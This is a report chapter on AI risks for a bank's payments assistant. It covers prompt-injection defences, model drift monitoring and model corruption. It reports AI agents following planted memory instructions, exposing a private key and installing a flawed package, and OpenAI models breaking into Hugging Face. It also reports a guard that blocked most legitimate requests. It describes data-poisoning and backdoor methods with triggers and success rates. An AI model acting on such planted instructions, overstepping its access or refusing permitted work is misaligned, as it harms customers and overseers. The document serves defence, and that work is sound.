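FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues at Microsoft propose, uses information-flow control, an older method of restricting where data can go and what it can influence. Every piece of data carries two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the system combines data, the result takes the stricter label. A summary of a trusted balance and an untrusted payment reference is therefore untrusted. If Anna and Ben may read one record, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both:

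{Anna, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}

FIDES hides only the data that would make the model's context less trusted. In a list of transactions, the model sees the amounts and dates, but a name such as REFERENCE_1 replaces each payment reference. The model can pass that name to a tool, or ask an isolated model to answer a question about the hidden text. The system can restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an injected instruction. If the main model opens the hidden text itself, its whole context becomes untrusted.

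Ordinary code then checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a payment only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. Another allows the agent to send information only to people with permission to read it.

With GPT-4o, FIDES allowed 21 successful injections when these checks were off and none when they were on. With the checks on, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an undefended agent. An ordinary agent with the same checks but without selective hiding of text completed 37.5%, so the hiding recovered some of the loss. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, did better with FIDES than GPT-4o did, which suggests that part of the remaining loss comes from the model and could shrink as models improve.

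A bank may not be able to match the perfect security score. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the test used it. A bank doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and if it marks payment references as trusted, an injection in one will pass the checks. The policies in the test also covered tool calls but treated replies to the user as harmless, whereas in the bunq test the harm came from the reply. Costa and colleagues note that a system can apply policies to replies as well, and a bank should do so.

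A bank may also lose less than these figures suggest, because many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a bank's assistant should arguably refuse to do anyway. Ma and colleagues' results support refusing such tasks. They ran adapted attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent in the banking simulation. The attacks succeeded in 14% of cases when the user specified the whole task, 23% when a document supplied details such as the payee, and 67% when a document determined the action itself. The last figure comes from only nine cases, but a bank can easily require customers to say what they want done with a document.

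ROPE, a lighter version of this approach, tracks only the origin of sensitive details, such as an account number, and blocks a tool call if the detail came from untrusted text. It reduced the completion rate for AgentDojo's ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. Some of ROPE's designers helped run that comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

A control's effect on task completion can also vary sharply with the task. Progent uses a language model to work out which tool calls a request needs, then blocks the rest. It also lowered scores on AgentDojo by at most 7 points, but with it both models completed less than 7% of the more open-ended tasks, down from 47% and 37%.

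### FinHarness and legitimate requests

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence built for financial agents and tested on FinVault with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests. FinHarness monitors the agent for signs of trouble while the agent works. It relies on rules and on the judgement of other models, so its guarantee is closer to a filter's than to CaMeL's.

Rules first score each customer message for warning signs, such as urgency, a large amount or an approval code that nobody issued. Other rules score each tool call before it runs, checking for problems such as a critical change attempted without any verification. A separate language model then judges the call and can block it. If the last five scores add up to more than 1.0, a stronger and more expensive model judges the call instead.

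In one attack, each of five steps scored 0.22, too low to raise an alarm on its own. The scores added up to 1.1, so FinHarness sent the fifth step to the stronger model. FinHarness also adds the warning signs to the agent's context, and in this case the agent passed the request to a human instead of approving it.

The agent in all these tests ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
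|---|---|---|
| Standard compliance prompt | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Hardened prompt | 28.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o judges every tool call | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, always with the stronger judge | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| An adapted version of InferAct, another guard | 0.9% | 8.4% |

The hardened prompt added eight general principles of financial defence. It stopped about a quarter of the attacks that had worked before, but it also reduced approvals of legitimate requests by 2.8 percentage points. That is three requests out of 107, and Jia and colleagues advise caution with differences below about five points. A stricter prompt may well make an agent refuse more legitimate requests, but this result is weak evidence for it. The evidence is much clearer for InferAct, a guard that stopped nearly every attack but left only 9 of the 107 legitimate requests approved. A bank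 that looked only at attack success would therefore choose a system its customers couldn't use.

FinHarness's advantage over having GPT-4o judge every call is too small to be statistically reliable. Its clearer benefit is lower cost, since it called the stronger judge 138 times, compared with 646 for the version that always used it. However, in a larger set of attacks, direct injections succeeded against it in 25% of 24 cases, compared with 8% when a cheap model judged every step. Jia and colleagues suggest adding a fast check that rejects obvious attacks.

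Even with no extra defence, the agent approved fewer than half of the legitimate requests, so it was far from ready for customers. Jia and colleagues did not test FinHarness against attackers who adapt, and they warn against assuming it would resist someone who knew its rules.

### Choosing controls for the payments assistant

Suppose the bank first launches a read-only version, which answers questions but can't prepare payments. An attacker can then do harm mainly through the reply, by showing the customer a false message or sending data out through a link. The bank should put most of its effort into the model's input and output:

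- **Input.** Software leaves payment references out of the context by default. If the customer asks about one, the app displays the original text next to the model's answer and labels it as the sender's words. To sort payments by purpose, an isolated model can read each reference and return one category from a fixed list.
- **Output.** The app shows replies as plain text, without outside links, images or unknown phone numbers. Only the app's ordinary code can ask the customer to log in.

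Added instructions and a filter that hides suspicious references are also worth having, since both need few resources. A full system like CaMeL would add little here. The customer loses some convenience, mostly when a question depends on what a sender wrote.

The version that makes payments needs all of this and a stronger design, because the invoice has to influence the payment. The best fit is a fixed plan with a check on where each detail came from. The customer names the action, and a quarantined model extracts the payee, amount and account number from the invoice. The bank's code then accepts the account number only if it matches a payee in the bank's own payment records or the customer typed it in. Notes in the assistant's memory don't count as payment records.

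In the plumber's case, the attacker's account number would fail this check. The app would ask the customer to enter the number from the printed invoice, which showed the plumber's real account, so the payment would go to the right place. If the attacker had changed the printed number too, this would be ordinary invoice fraud, and the bank's check on the payee's name would be the next defence. An injection could also inflate the amount, so the bank still needs payment limits and human approval.

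Customers have to type in an account number when they pay someone for the first time or when a payee really has changed banks, as they would without an assistant. The check adds no work for repeat bills, which are likely to be most of what such an assistant pays. This is a much smaller loss than with FIDES, where half of the banking tasks in AgentDojo were lost. The loss is smaller because the bank can write one precise rule for the one dangerous tool its assistant has.

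## Detecting and correcting model drift

The right remedy for model drift depends on whether the inputs, the relation between inputs and outcomes, or the model itself has changed.

### Three causes of drift

Inputs change when a model receives a different mix of cases. If a bank begins advertising to students, more of its loan applicants will have low incomes and short credit histories. Students may be no riskier than before, but the model learned little about them, so its estimates for them are less reliable. An assistant's inputs change too. FINOS note that users find new ways to interact with a system, producing untested requests, and that edits to a document store change what the assistant retrieves.

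The relation between inputs and outcomes can change even when the inputs stay the same. A restaurant worker with a steady income and no missed payments may be a safe borrower in a normal year and a risky one when restaurants are closing. The application looks the same in both years, so a check on inputs alone will miss the change.

The third cause is a change in the model. A scoring model that the bank runs itself changes only when the bank retrains it, but a rented language model can change whenever its supplier updates it or moves it to other hardware.

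Researchers often call the first cause data drift and the second concept drift, but usage varies. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "concept drift" has traditionally covered both. A bank's reports are clearer if they describe the cause in plain words.

Some recent work on agents uses similar language for a different problem, in which performance declines within a single task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), agents followed a hidden chain of links, one tool call at a time. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with four steps and 7% of the time with sixteen. The models tested are now old, so the figures are out of date, but the chance of failure still compounds with each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes a sixteen-step task about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). This isn't drift, because the agent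 itself hasn't got worse over time, but it can look like drift if customers start giving the assistant longer tasks. Evidence that agents decay over months of use is thin. The 42% fall in task success in *Agent Drift* (2026) is a projection from a simulation.

### Why the warning comes late

None of the three causes looks like a security incident, because a language model that has got worse still returns fluent answers in the normal time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures of this kind, warns that alarms based on error rates do not go off when a supplier updates the model without notice. It gives a detection time of one day to several weeks and recommends monitoring the answers themselves, for example their length and similarity to earlier ones.

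The best evidence about a scoring model is what later happened to the loan or the payment, which takes time to learn. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default rate of 5% over 12 months. The lender has to wait the full year to see whether about five of them default, and in the meantime it approves other loans with the same model.

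Banks usually learn of fraud sooner, but the delay varies. A customer may spot a stolen-card payment within days, while the victim of an investment scam may believe for months that the money is growing. Until the victim complains, the bank's records count the payment as genuine, so the latest month shows less fraud than occurred. To compare months fairly, an analyst can count only the frauds that customers reported within, say, 30 days of each payment.

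The pandemic showed how quickly models can go wrong. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports that about 35% of the 26 banks surveyed in August 2020 said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, attribute this to changes in both the data and its statistical properties. Unemployment rose and lenders let borrowers postpone mortgage payments, so banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well. The banks rated the effect only as small or large, so the survey does not show what it cost them. Gradual changes in customers' habits are harder to notice than a pandemic, which supports the Bank's call for more continuous monitoring.

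### The population stability index

Since outcomes arrive late, banks look for an earlier signal by comparing today's customers with those in the data used to build the model. The most common measure in credit risk is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts customers into bins, usually by score, and compares the share expected in each bin with the actual share:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

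Here Σ means the sum over all bins and ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so each bin adds zero or a positive amount, and a gain in one bin can't cancel a loss in another. Suppose each of five bins held 20% of customers when the bank built its model, and the shares are now 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%.

| Bin | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
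|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.135 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. A result of 0.135 therefore calls for investigation.

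These thresholds have a weak basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 example by Lewis, who coined the index's name. Lewis did not link them to the number of customers or to the size of shift that would harm a model.

The customary thresholds give the same verdict on a PSI value regardless of the number of customers, but that number strongly affects whether chance could explain the value. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of customers roughly follows a chi-square distribution, a standard reference for chance variation, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. With 50 customers, the example gives 50 × 0.135 ≈ 6.8, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 15% of the time. With 5,000 customers, it gives about 677, which chance can't plausibly explain.

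Potgieter and colleagues simulated the consequences with ten bins. With 50 customers and no real change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of runs, so nearly a quarter of sound models would have appeared to need rebuilding. With 500 customers and a moderate real shift, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of runs. This low rate is expected, because the true index for that shift was 0.1 and larger samples give estimates closer to the true value. The thresholds can't determine whether a shift of that size harms the bank's decisions.

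Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank first decide how much the share of customers in any one bin may change, for instance by five percentage points, and then use a chi-square statistic whose threshold depends on that tolerance, the number of customers and the number of bins. This is better than using a fixed threshold from 1994 because the bank has to state how much change it can tolerate. A bank that keeps the PSI should at least report the numbers of customers and bins with it.

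Indexes of this type do not measure accuracy. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender entering the market and checking everyone's credit record. A scorecard that treats frequent credit checks as a warning sign will then rate every customer as riskier, although nobody has become less able to repay. Opposite shifts in two inputs can also leave the average predicted default rate unchanged, so analysts should check each input as well as the final score. The index also cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because the restaurant worker stays in the same bin even when the risk of default changes.

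### How suppliers' models change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of drift in language models, and it also shows how drift can be mismeasured. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The most widely reported result came from a test with 500 prime numbers. GPT-4 correctly called 97.6% of them prime in March and only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

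In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the test was flawed because it used only prime numbers. The March version called almost every number prime, the June version called almost every number composite, and in most cases neither did the calculation. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, all the versions did about equally badly. The abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper now reports that accuracy at telling primes from composites fell from 84% to 51%.

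Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability. A change in behaviour alone can still disrupt a bank's systems. In the same study, the June version of GPT-4 often added extra text around its code, so the code no longer ran as delivered. Similarly, if a model adds a sentence to a payment tool call that the bank's program expects in an exact format, the payment fails.

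Chen and colleagues compared two versions with different dates, so they did not show that a supplier had changed a model without saying so. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on unannounced changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (connections through which suppliers offer a model) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. These probabilities normally fluctuate a little, but a large, sudden jump suggests that the supplier has changed the model or the system that runs it.

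The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. None occurred on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. The causes are unconfirmed. Two suppliers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. A shift in probabilities may also be too small for any customer to notice. The method is still a cheap first check, at about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace disclosed the probabilities it needs.

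Model drift can change how a model treats people, even when the model's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 and compared the results with another group's from August. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones. By October, the ratio had reversed. Differences between the two groups' methods could explain part of this, but a change in ChatGPT-5 is more likely because GPT-4o's results were about the same in both tests.

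Quality can also fall without the supplier intending any change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so one customer could get a series of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's platform, so the quality of the same model depended on where a bank bought access to it. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

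Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding product in March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. None of them affected customers who connected to the model directly. One change was an added instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. A bank can cause the same kind of problem by editing its assistant's instructions, so such an edit needs the same tests as a new model.

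### Fixed test sets

A bank can't see most of these changes directly, but it can look for them by rerunning a fixed test set, which is a list of cases with known acceptable results. The bank reruns the set after every change it knows about, and on a schedule to catch the others. For the payments assistant, one case might pair an invoice and a request with the correct payment order. Another might ask the assistant to split a €900 bill, which it should refuse to do. The set needs both kinds of case because an assistant that refused everything would get full marks on a set containing only requests to refuse, much as a model that always answered "prime" did in 2023.

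*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends scoring each type of risk separately. The bank first writes down the behaviour it requires, with a threshold for each category, and reviews any update that misses a threshold before adopting it. For the payments assistant, the bank might require a correct format in every tool call, no payments to unapproved accounts, and correct answers to at least 95% of ordinary questions. An update that raised accuracy on ordinary questions to 98% but paid one unapproved account would go to review, even though its overall score had improved.

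Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial, with 25 coding prompts and seven Claude models. Database and login functions were mostly stable across versions, while tasks that required a strict output format often broke. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one of them the next. They suspect the supplier changed the model without notice, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could also explain the failure. They set their thresholds by intuition and regard finding better ones as an open problem.

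Statistics can at least help to separate a real decline from noise. Suppose a bank has 500 cases. The old version passes 480 and the new one 465. Comparing the versions case by case, the bank finds that 25 cases newly fail and 10 newly pass. McNemar's test uses only these two numbers:

(25 − 10)² ÷ (25 + 10) = 225 ÷ 35 ≈ 6.4

If the two versions were equally good, new failures and new passes would be about equally common, and a result of 6.4 or more would occur only about 1% of the time, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of the test that looks only for declines. This version treats each of the 35 changed cases as a coin toss, which puts the chance of 25 or more new failures at about 0.8%.

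The totals alone can be misleading. Suppose passes on a harder test fall from 300 to 285, again by 15, but 100 cases newly fail and 85 newly pass. The statistical test now gives 225 ÷ 185 ≈ 1.2, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 27% of the time. The bank therefore has to keep the result of every case as well as the score.

Results on some test cases change even when the model does not. Kübler and colleagues explain that tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on what else the server is processing, can alter an answer even when deliberate randomness is switched off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore starts by running the same model twice and checking that the measured difference is close to zero. In Kaplan's tests, more of the noise came from the model's own variability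 than from the AI judge that scored the answers. A bank whose tests showed the same pattern would gain more from adding questions than from using a better judge.

Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning can hide drift. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before it answered, its behaviour looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. When reasoning was switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The experiment used deliberately bad training data and only two small models, one of which could reason, so the effect may differ in a bank's system. Even so, if the bank shortens its assistant's reasoning to save money, it should rerun the tests at the new setting, because they add little expense.

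A statistically significant result does not show how serious a decline is. Someone should read the 25 new failures, because a single payment to a stranger matters more than 24 clumsily worded replies. A bank that tests every week with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time can expect two or three false alarms a year, so it should repeat a failed test before it acts. Between tests, it can track a daily figure, such as the share of conversations in which customers ask for a human. Change-point detection, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* describes, raises an alarm when the recent values no longer seem to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

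### Correcting drift

SR 26-2, the model-risk guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies, describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. An effective monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems before and after the bank approves the model. If errors keep exceeding the bank's own thresholds, the agencies suggest adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. They also consider it sound practice to understand the design and development data of a supplier's model, and to document and justify any customisation. These practices are also sensible for rented language models, even though the guidance excludes such models.

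*Recalibration* suits a scoring model that still ranks customers correctly but gives the wrong probabilities. Suppose a bank predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default, and 3% did. The predicted odds of default were 0.02 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.0204, and the actual odds were 0.03 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.0309, about 1.5 times as high. The bank can multiply every borrower's predicted odds by 1.5, which turns an estimate of 10% into one of about 14%. This keeps the borrowers in the same order, so it can't help if the model now ranks risky borrowers as safe. The bank then has to rebuild the model with newer data. Until the new model is ready, it can use an overlay, a manual adjustment such as sending all applications from restaurant workers to a loan officer.

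*Pinned versions* deal with changes by a supplier. The bank asks for a specific dated version of the language model, which the supplier agrees not to replace. This gives the bank time to test the next version. Pinning doesn't freeze the servers and software that run the model, so it might not have prevented the routing errors at Anthropic. Suppliers also retire old versions. OpenAI kept them for only a few months in 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. A bank that stays on an old version too long can also miss improvements in resistance to prompt injection.

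*Notice clauses* in the contract should cover changes to hidden instructions, safety filters, default settings and hardware, as well as to the model's weights. The bank also needs a period in which both versions are available, since notice is of little use if the old version disappears the same day. The bank still has to run its own tests, because a supplier can't give notice of a fault it hasn't found. Anthropic, for example, introduced the routing bug on 5 August and didn't open its investigation until late that month.

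With *parallel running*, the new version receives copies of real requests while the old version continues to serve customers. The new version's tool calls must go to a dummy payment system, or the same payment could be made twice. Parallel running reveals problems that a fixed test set misses, because customers ask things no tester thought of. However, it roughly doubles the cost of running the model and sends personal data through a second system. Once the results look good, the bank can move a small share of customers to the new version before moving the rest.

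*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. The bank has to store the model version, instructions, tool descriptions and settings together, because instructions written for the new model may work badly with the old one. Rollback is the quickest remedy when an update caused the decline, but it doesn't help when conditions have changed. Last year's fraud model, for example, was trained on data that resembles this year's customers even less. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the bank may have to make the assistant read-only or halt it.

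### When fraudsters adapt

Fraud models face a further difficulty because some of the people they score are trying to evade them. Suppose a fraud model tends to stop first payments of more than €300 to a new payee. Fraudsters notice which payments go through and start sending €290. A €290 payment is now riskier than it used to be, so the attack has changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, which is model drift.

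The population stability index (PSI) barely changes when fraudsters shift from high to low scores. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and every fraudster moves from the highest of five equal score bins to the lowest. The share of payments in each of those two bins changes by only 0.1 percentage points, and the PSI is about 0.00001. The bank could be missing all its fraud while the index showed a stable population.

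When fraudsters adapt, their payments tend to cluster just below a limit, often coming from recently opened accounts and soon after the bank has changed a rule. An ordinary shift, such as customers taking up instant transfers, usually spreads across many kinds of account. These signs are suggestive at best, since a popular product priced at €299 would also produce a cluster. The fraud and model teams should therefore investigate together, because each has only part of the evidence.

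How quickly the bank should retrain also depends on which explanation is right. It should retrain quickly on the newest confirmed cases if fraudsters have simply changed their habits, but if someone is tampering with the training examples, faster retraining only makes the model learn from the corrupted examples sooner. A fixed test set helps here too, because the bank can run the retrained model on confirmed frauds from before the change and hold back its release if it no longer catches the kinds of fraud that the old model did.

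## Preventing and detecting model corruption

Model corruption here means accidental or deliberate damage to a model's training data, weights, stored memory or reference documents. It excludes model drift and any prompt injection whose effects end with the conversation. The term has no settled definition. Researchers more often write about data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in training data, or about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input (the trigger) switches on. ProSight's *The OCC's Two-Sided AI Warning for Banks* quotes the OCC as listing "data poisoning issues" among the challenges of newer AI. Neither term covers accidents, such as an employee loading last year's fee schedule by mistake.

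### Where damage can enter

| Entry point | Who could write to it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's original training data | Anyone whose web pages the developer collects | Until the developer replaces the model, and possibly longer if the next one uses the same data |
| Fine-tuning data and feedback labels | Bank staff, contractors, and customers who report fraud or fail to | Until the bank corrects the data and retrains |
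| Downloaded weights and software libraries | The publisher, the hosting site, or anyone who takes over their accounts | Until the bank replaces the files and anything they installed |
| Reference documents | Staff with publishing rights, and outside authors whose documents they load | Until the bank deletes the document and the copies its search software made |
| An agent's stored memory | The agent, using text from customers, invoices and payment references | Until someone deletes the note or it expires |

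Restarting the system clears the model's context but removes none of this damage, because the software reloads the same weights, documents and notes from storage.

A downloaded model contains both weights and code, and they need different checks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malicious code in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the file. Ordinary malware scanners can look for such code, but they can't find a backdoor in the weights, because it is learned behaviour stored only as numbers.

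### The 250-document study

Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that, to corrupt a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would be impractical for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

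The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models received more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. This gave 24 combinations, each trained three times, for 72 models in total.

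The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text are, so it is low for fluent writing and high for random tokens. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

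With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a minute share of the largest model's training text:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, more than twenty times their share for the other model. The attack worked on both, so the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the text.

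Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that banks are more likely to do themselves. They taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that many good examples make a few bad ones harmless.

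The study does not show how likely a bank's language model is to contain a backdoor. The researchers did not give their models the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and their largest model had 13 billion weights, probably far fewer than some of today's models. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. An attacker also has to get documents into a developer's training data, which Anthropic considers a greater obstacle than writing 250 of them. The 250-document figure does not apply to a fraud-scoring model, which learns from payment records.

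### Backdoors that lead to actions

In a later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could survive further training and make an agent run an attacker's command whenever the trigger appeared. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer.

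The backdoor survived in tests where the agent had 32 attempts at each task and the attack counted as successful if at least one attempt produced the command. When the trigger was ordinary text that users might include in their own requests, the attack succeeded in 92.7% of cases on the largest model and 13.1% on the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string in outside text, the success rate on the largest model was 10.5%. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command.

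Harmful actions seem much harder to plant than gibberish, because the attacker needed far more poisoned text. The poison behind these results made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. In single training runs with the rare trigger, cutting it to 2,500 documents reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. However, vulnerability rose with every increase in model size tested.

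Hu and colleagues recommend controlling where training data comes from. But they doubt that filters can catch such small amounts of poisoned data, some of it in ordinary prose, so they consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before those actions take effect. A bank that rents its model can't inspect the training data, so it has little choice but to check actions. For example, ordinary code enforces the rule that the payments assistant may use only account numbers that are in the bank's payment records or that the customer typed, so the rule works just as well when the model is corrupted.

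### Why accuracy tests can miss a hidden trigger

Hu and colleagues' poisoned models would have passed an ordinary capability test. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks before further training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 models with backdoors and found that these also still did well on normal tasks.

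An accuracy test measures performance on typical cases, and an attacker chooses a trigger that typical cases don't contain. Suppose a trigger occurs in one ordinary request in a million. The chance that a test set of 10,000 requests includes it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Even then, the single wrong answer would lower the model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Testers also can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of just three tokens.

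Testing a scoring model may not reveal corrupted training data if the test data comes from the same source. For example, if an insider has relabelled frauds against one merchant as genuine transactions and some of those records end up in the test set, a model that misses those frauds will be marked correct on them.

### "Bad Memory" and stored instructions

An agent's memory is much easier for outsiders to reach than its model's weights, and corrupting memory requires no training. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with two models each. The agents worked for a fictional user and kept their memory in text files. The researchers placed a harmful instruction in one of those files, gave the agent an ordinary task and checked whether it followed the instruction. They ran ten trials for each combination of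 model and instruction.

One instruction would have exposed the user's private key, a secret used for logging in. Another was for the agent to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. The last was to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money.

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran three sessions in a row and checked whether the instruction was still in memory at the end. The last column of the table shows the average across the three instructions.

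| Model | Exposed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card | Instruction still in memory after three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73.3% |

Opus 4.7 never exposed the key or recommended the card, but it left more of the harmful instructions in place than any other model. In one case it warned the user about the credit card instruction and offered to delete it rather than doing so on its own. That caution is reasonable, since an agent that freely deletes its user's notes causes other problems. But if a bank later moves the assistant to a cheaper model, the instruction will still be there, and the new model might follow it.

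A zero in the table doesn't always mean the model behaved safely. GPT-5.2 never installed the package itself, but in one example it copied the instruction into a more trusted file and told the user to install the package. Ten trials are also too few to rule out occasional failures.

An agent's own work can make later attacks easier. In the three-session experiment, Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first attempts and 100% of second attempts. Gadgil and colleagues explain that by the second attempt, the harmful code was already in a file the agent had written, and the agent treated it as normal.

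The researchers assumed that the harmful text was already in memory. When they tried to make the agents copy it there from outside content, they rarely succeeded. The payments assistant may be more exposed, because it is meant to save details from invoices. A false account number would also be harder to notice than the credit card instruction, because it would look like any other fact about the plumber, while the instruction contradicted another rule in the agent's files.

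### Supply-chain incidents in 2025–26

Attackers have already tampered with agents' memory outside the laboratory. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious agent add-ons, called "skills", that altered memory files to make the attack persist. They also describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory across all of a user's projects. Anthropic has since blocked that method.

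In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website from which many organisations download AI models. *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (Crosman, 2026) says the intrusion did not directly affect the financial industry, but treats it as a warning to banks that are deploying agents.

As far as the published accounts show, none of these cases involved a bank. As with prompt injection, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that banks have escaped such attacks. The incidents show that a bank can receive damaged material from a supplier or website it has good reason to trust.

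### Recorded origins, hashes and signatures

The first control is a record of the source, date, version and approver of each dataset, model, library and document, and of what the bank built from it. If the bank discovers that a contractor mislabelled 4,000 payments in March, it can then find every model trained on them. For a fine-tuned model, the record should include the original model as well as the added training data. If a supplier refuses to disclose its training data, the bank should record that gap too.

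The bank needs to know whether a model file has changed. It can use a hash, a type of checksum that changes if even one of the model's billions of weights does. The bank calculates the hash when it approves the model, stores it where the people who manage the model can't edit it, and checks the file against it each time the model loads.

A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but not that it was sound to begin with. If a model already had a backdoor when the bank downloaded it, the hash will still match.

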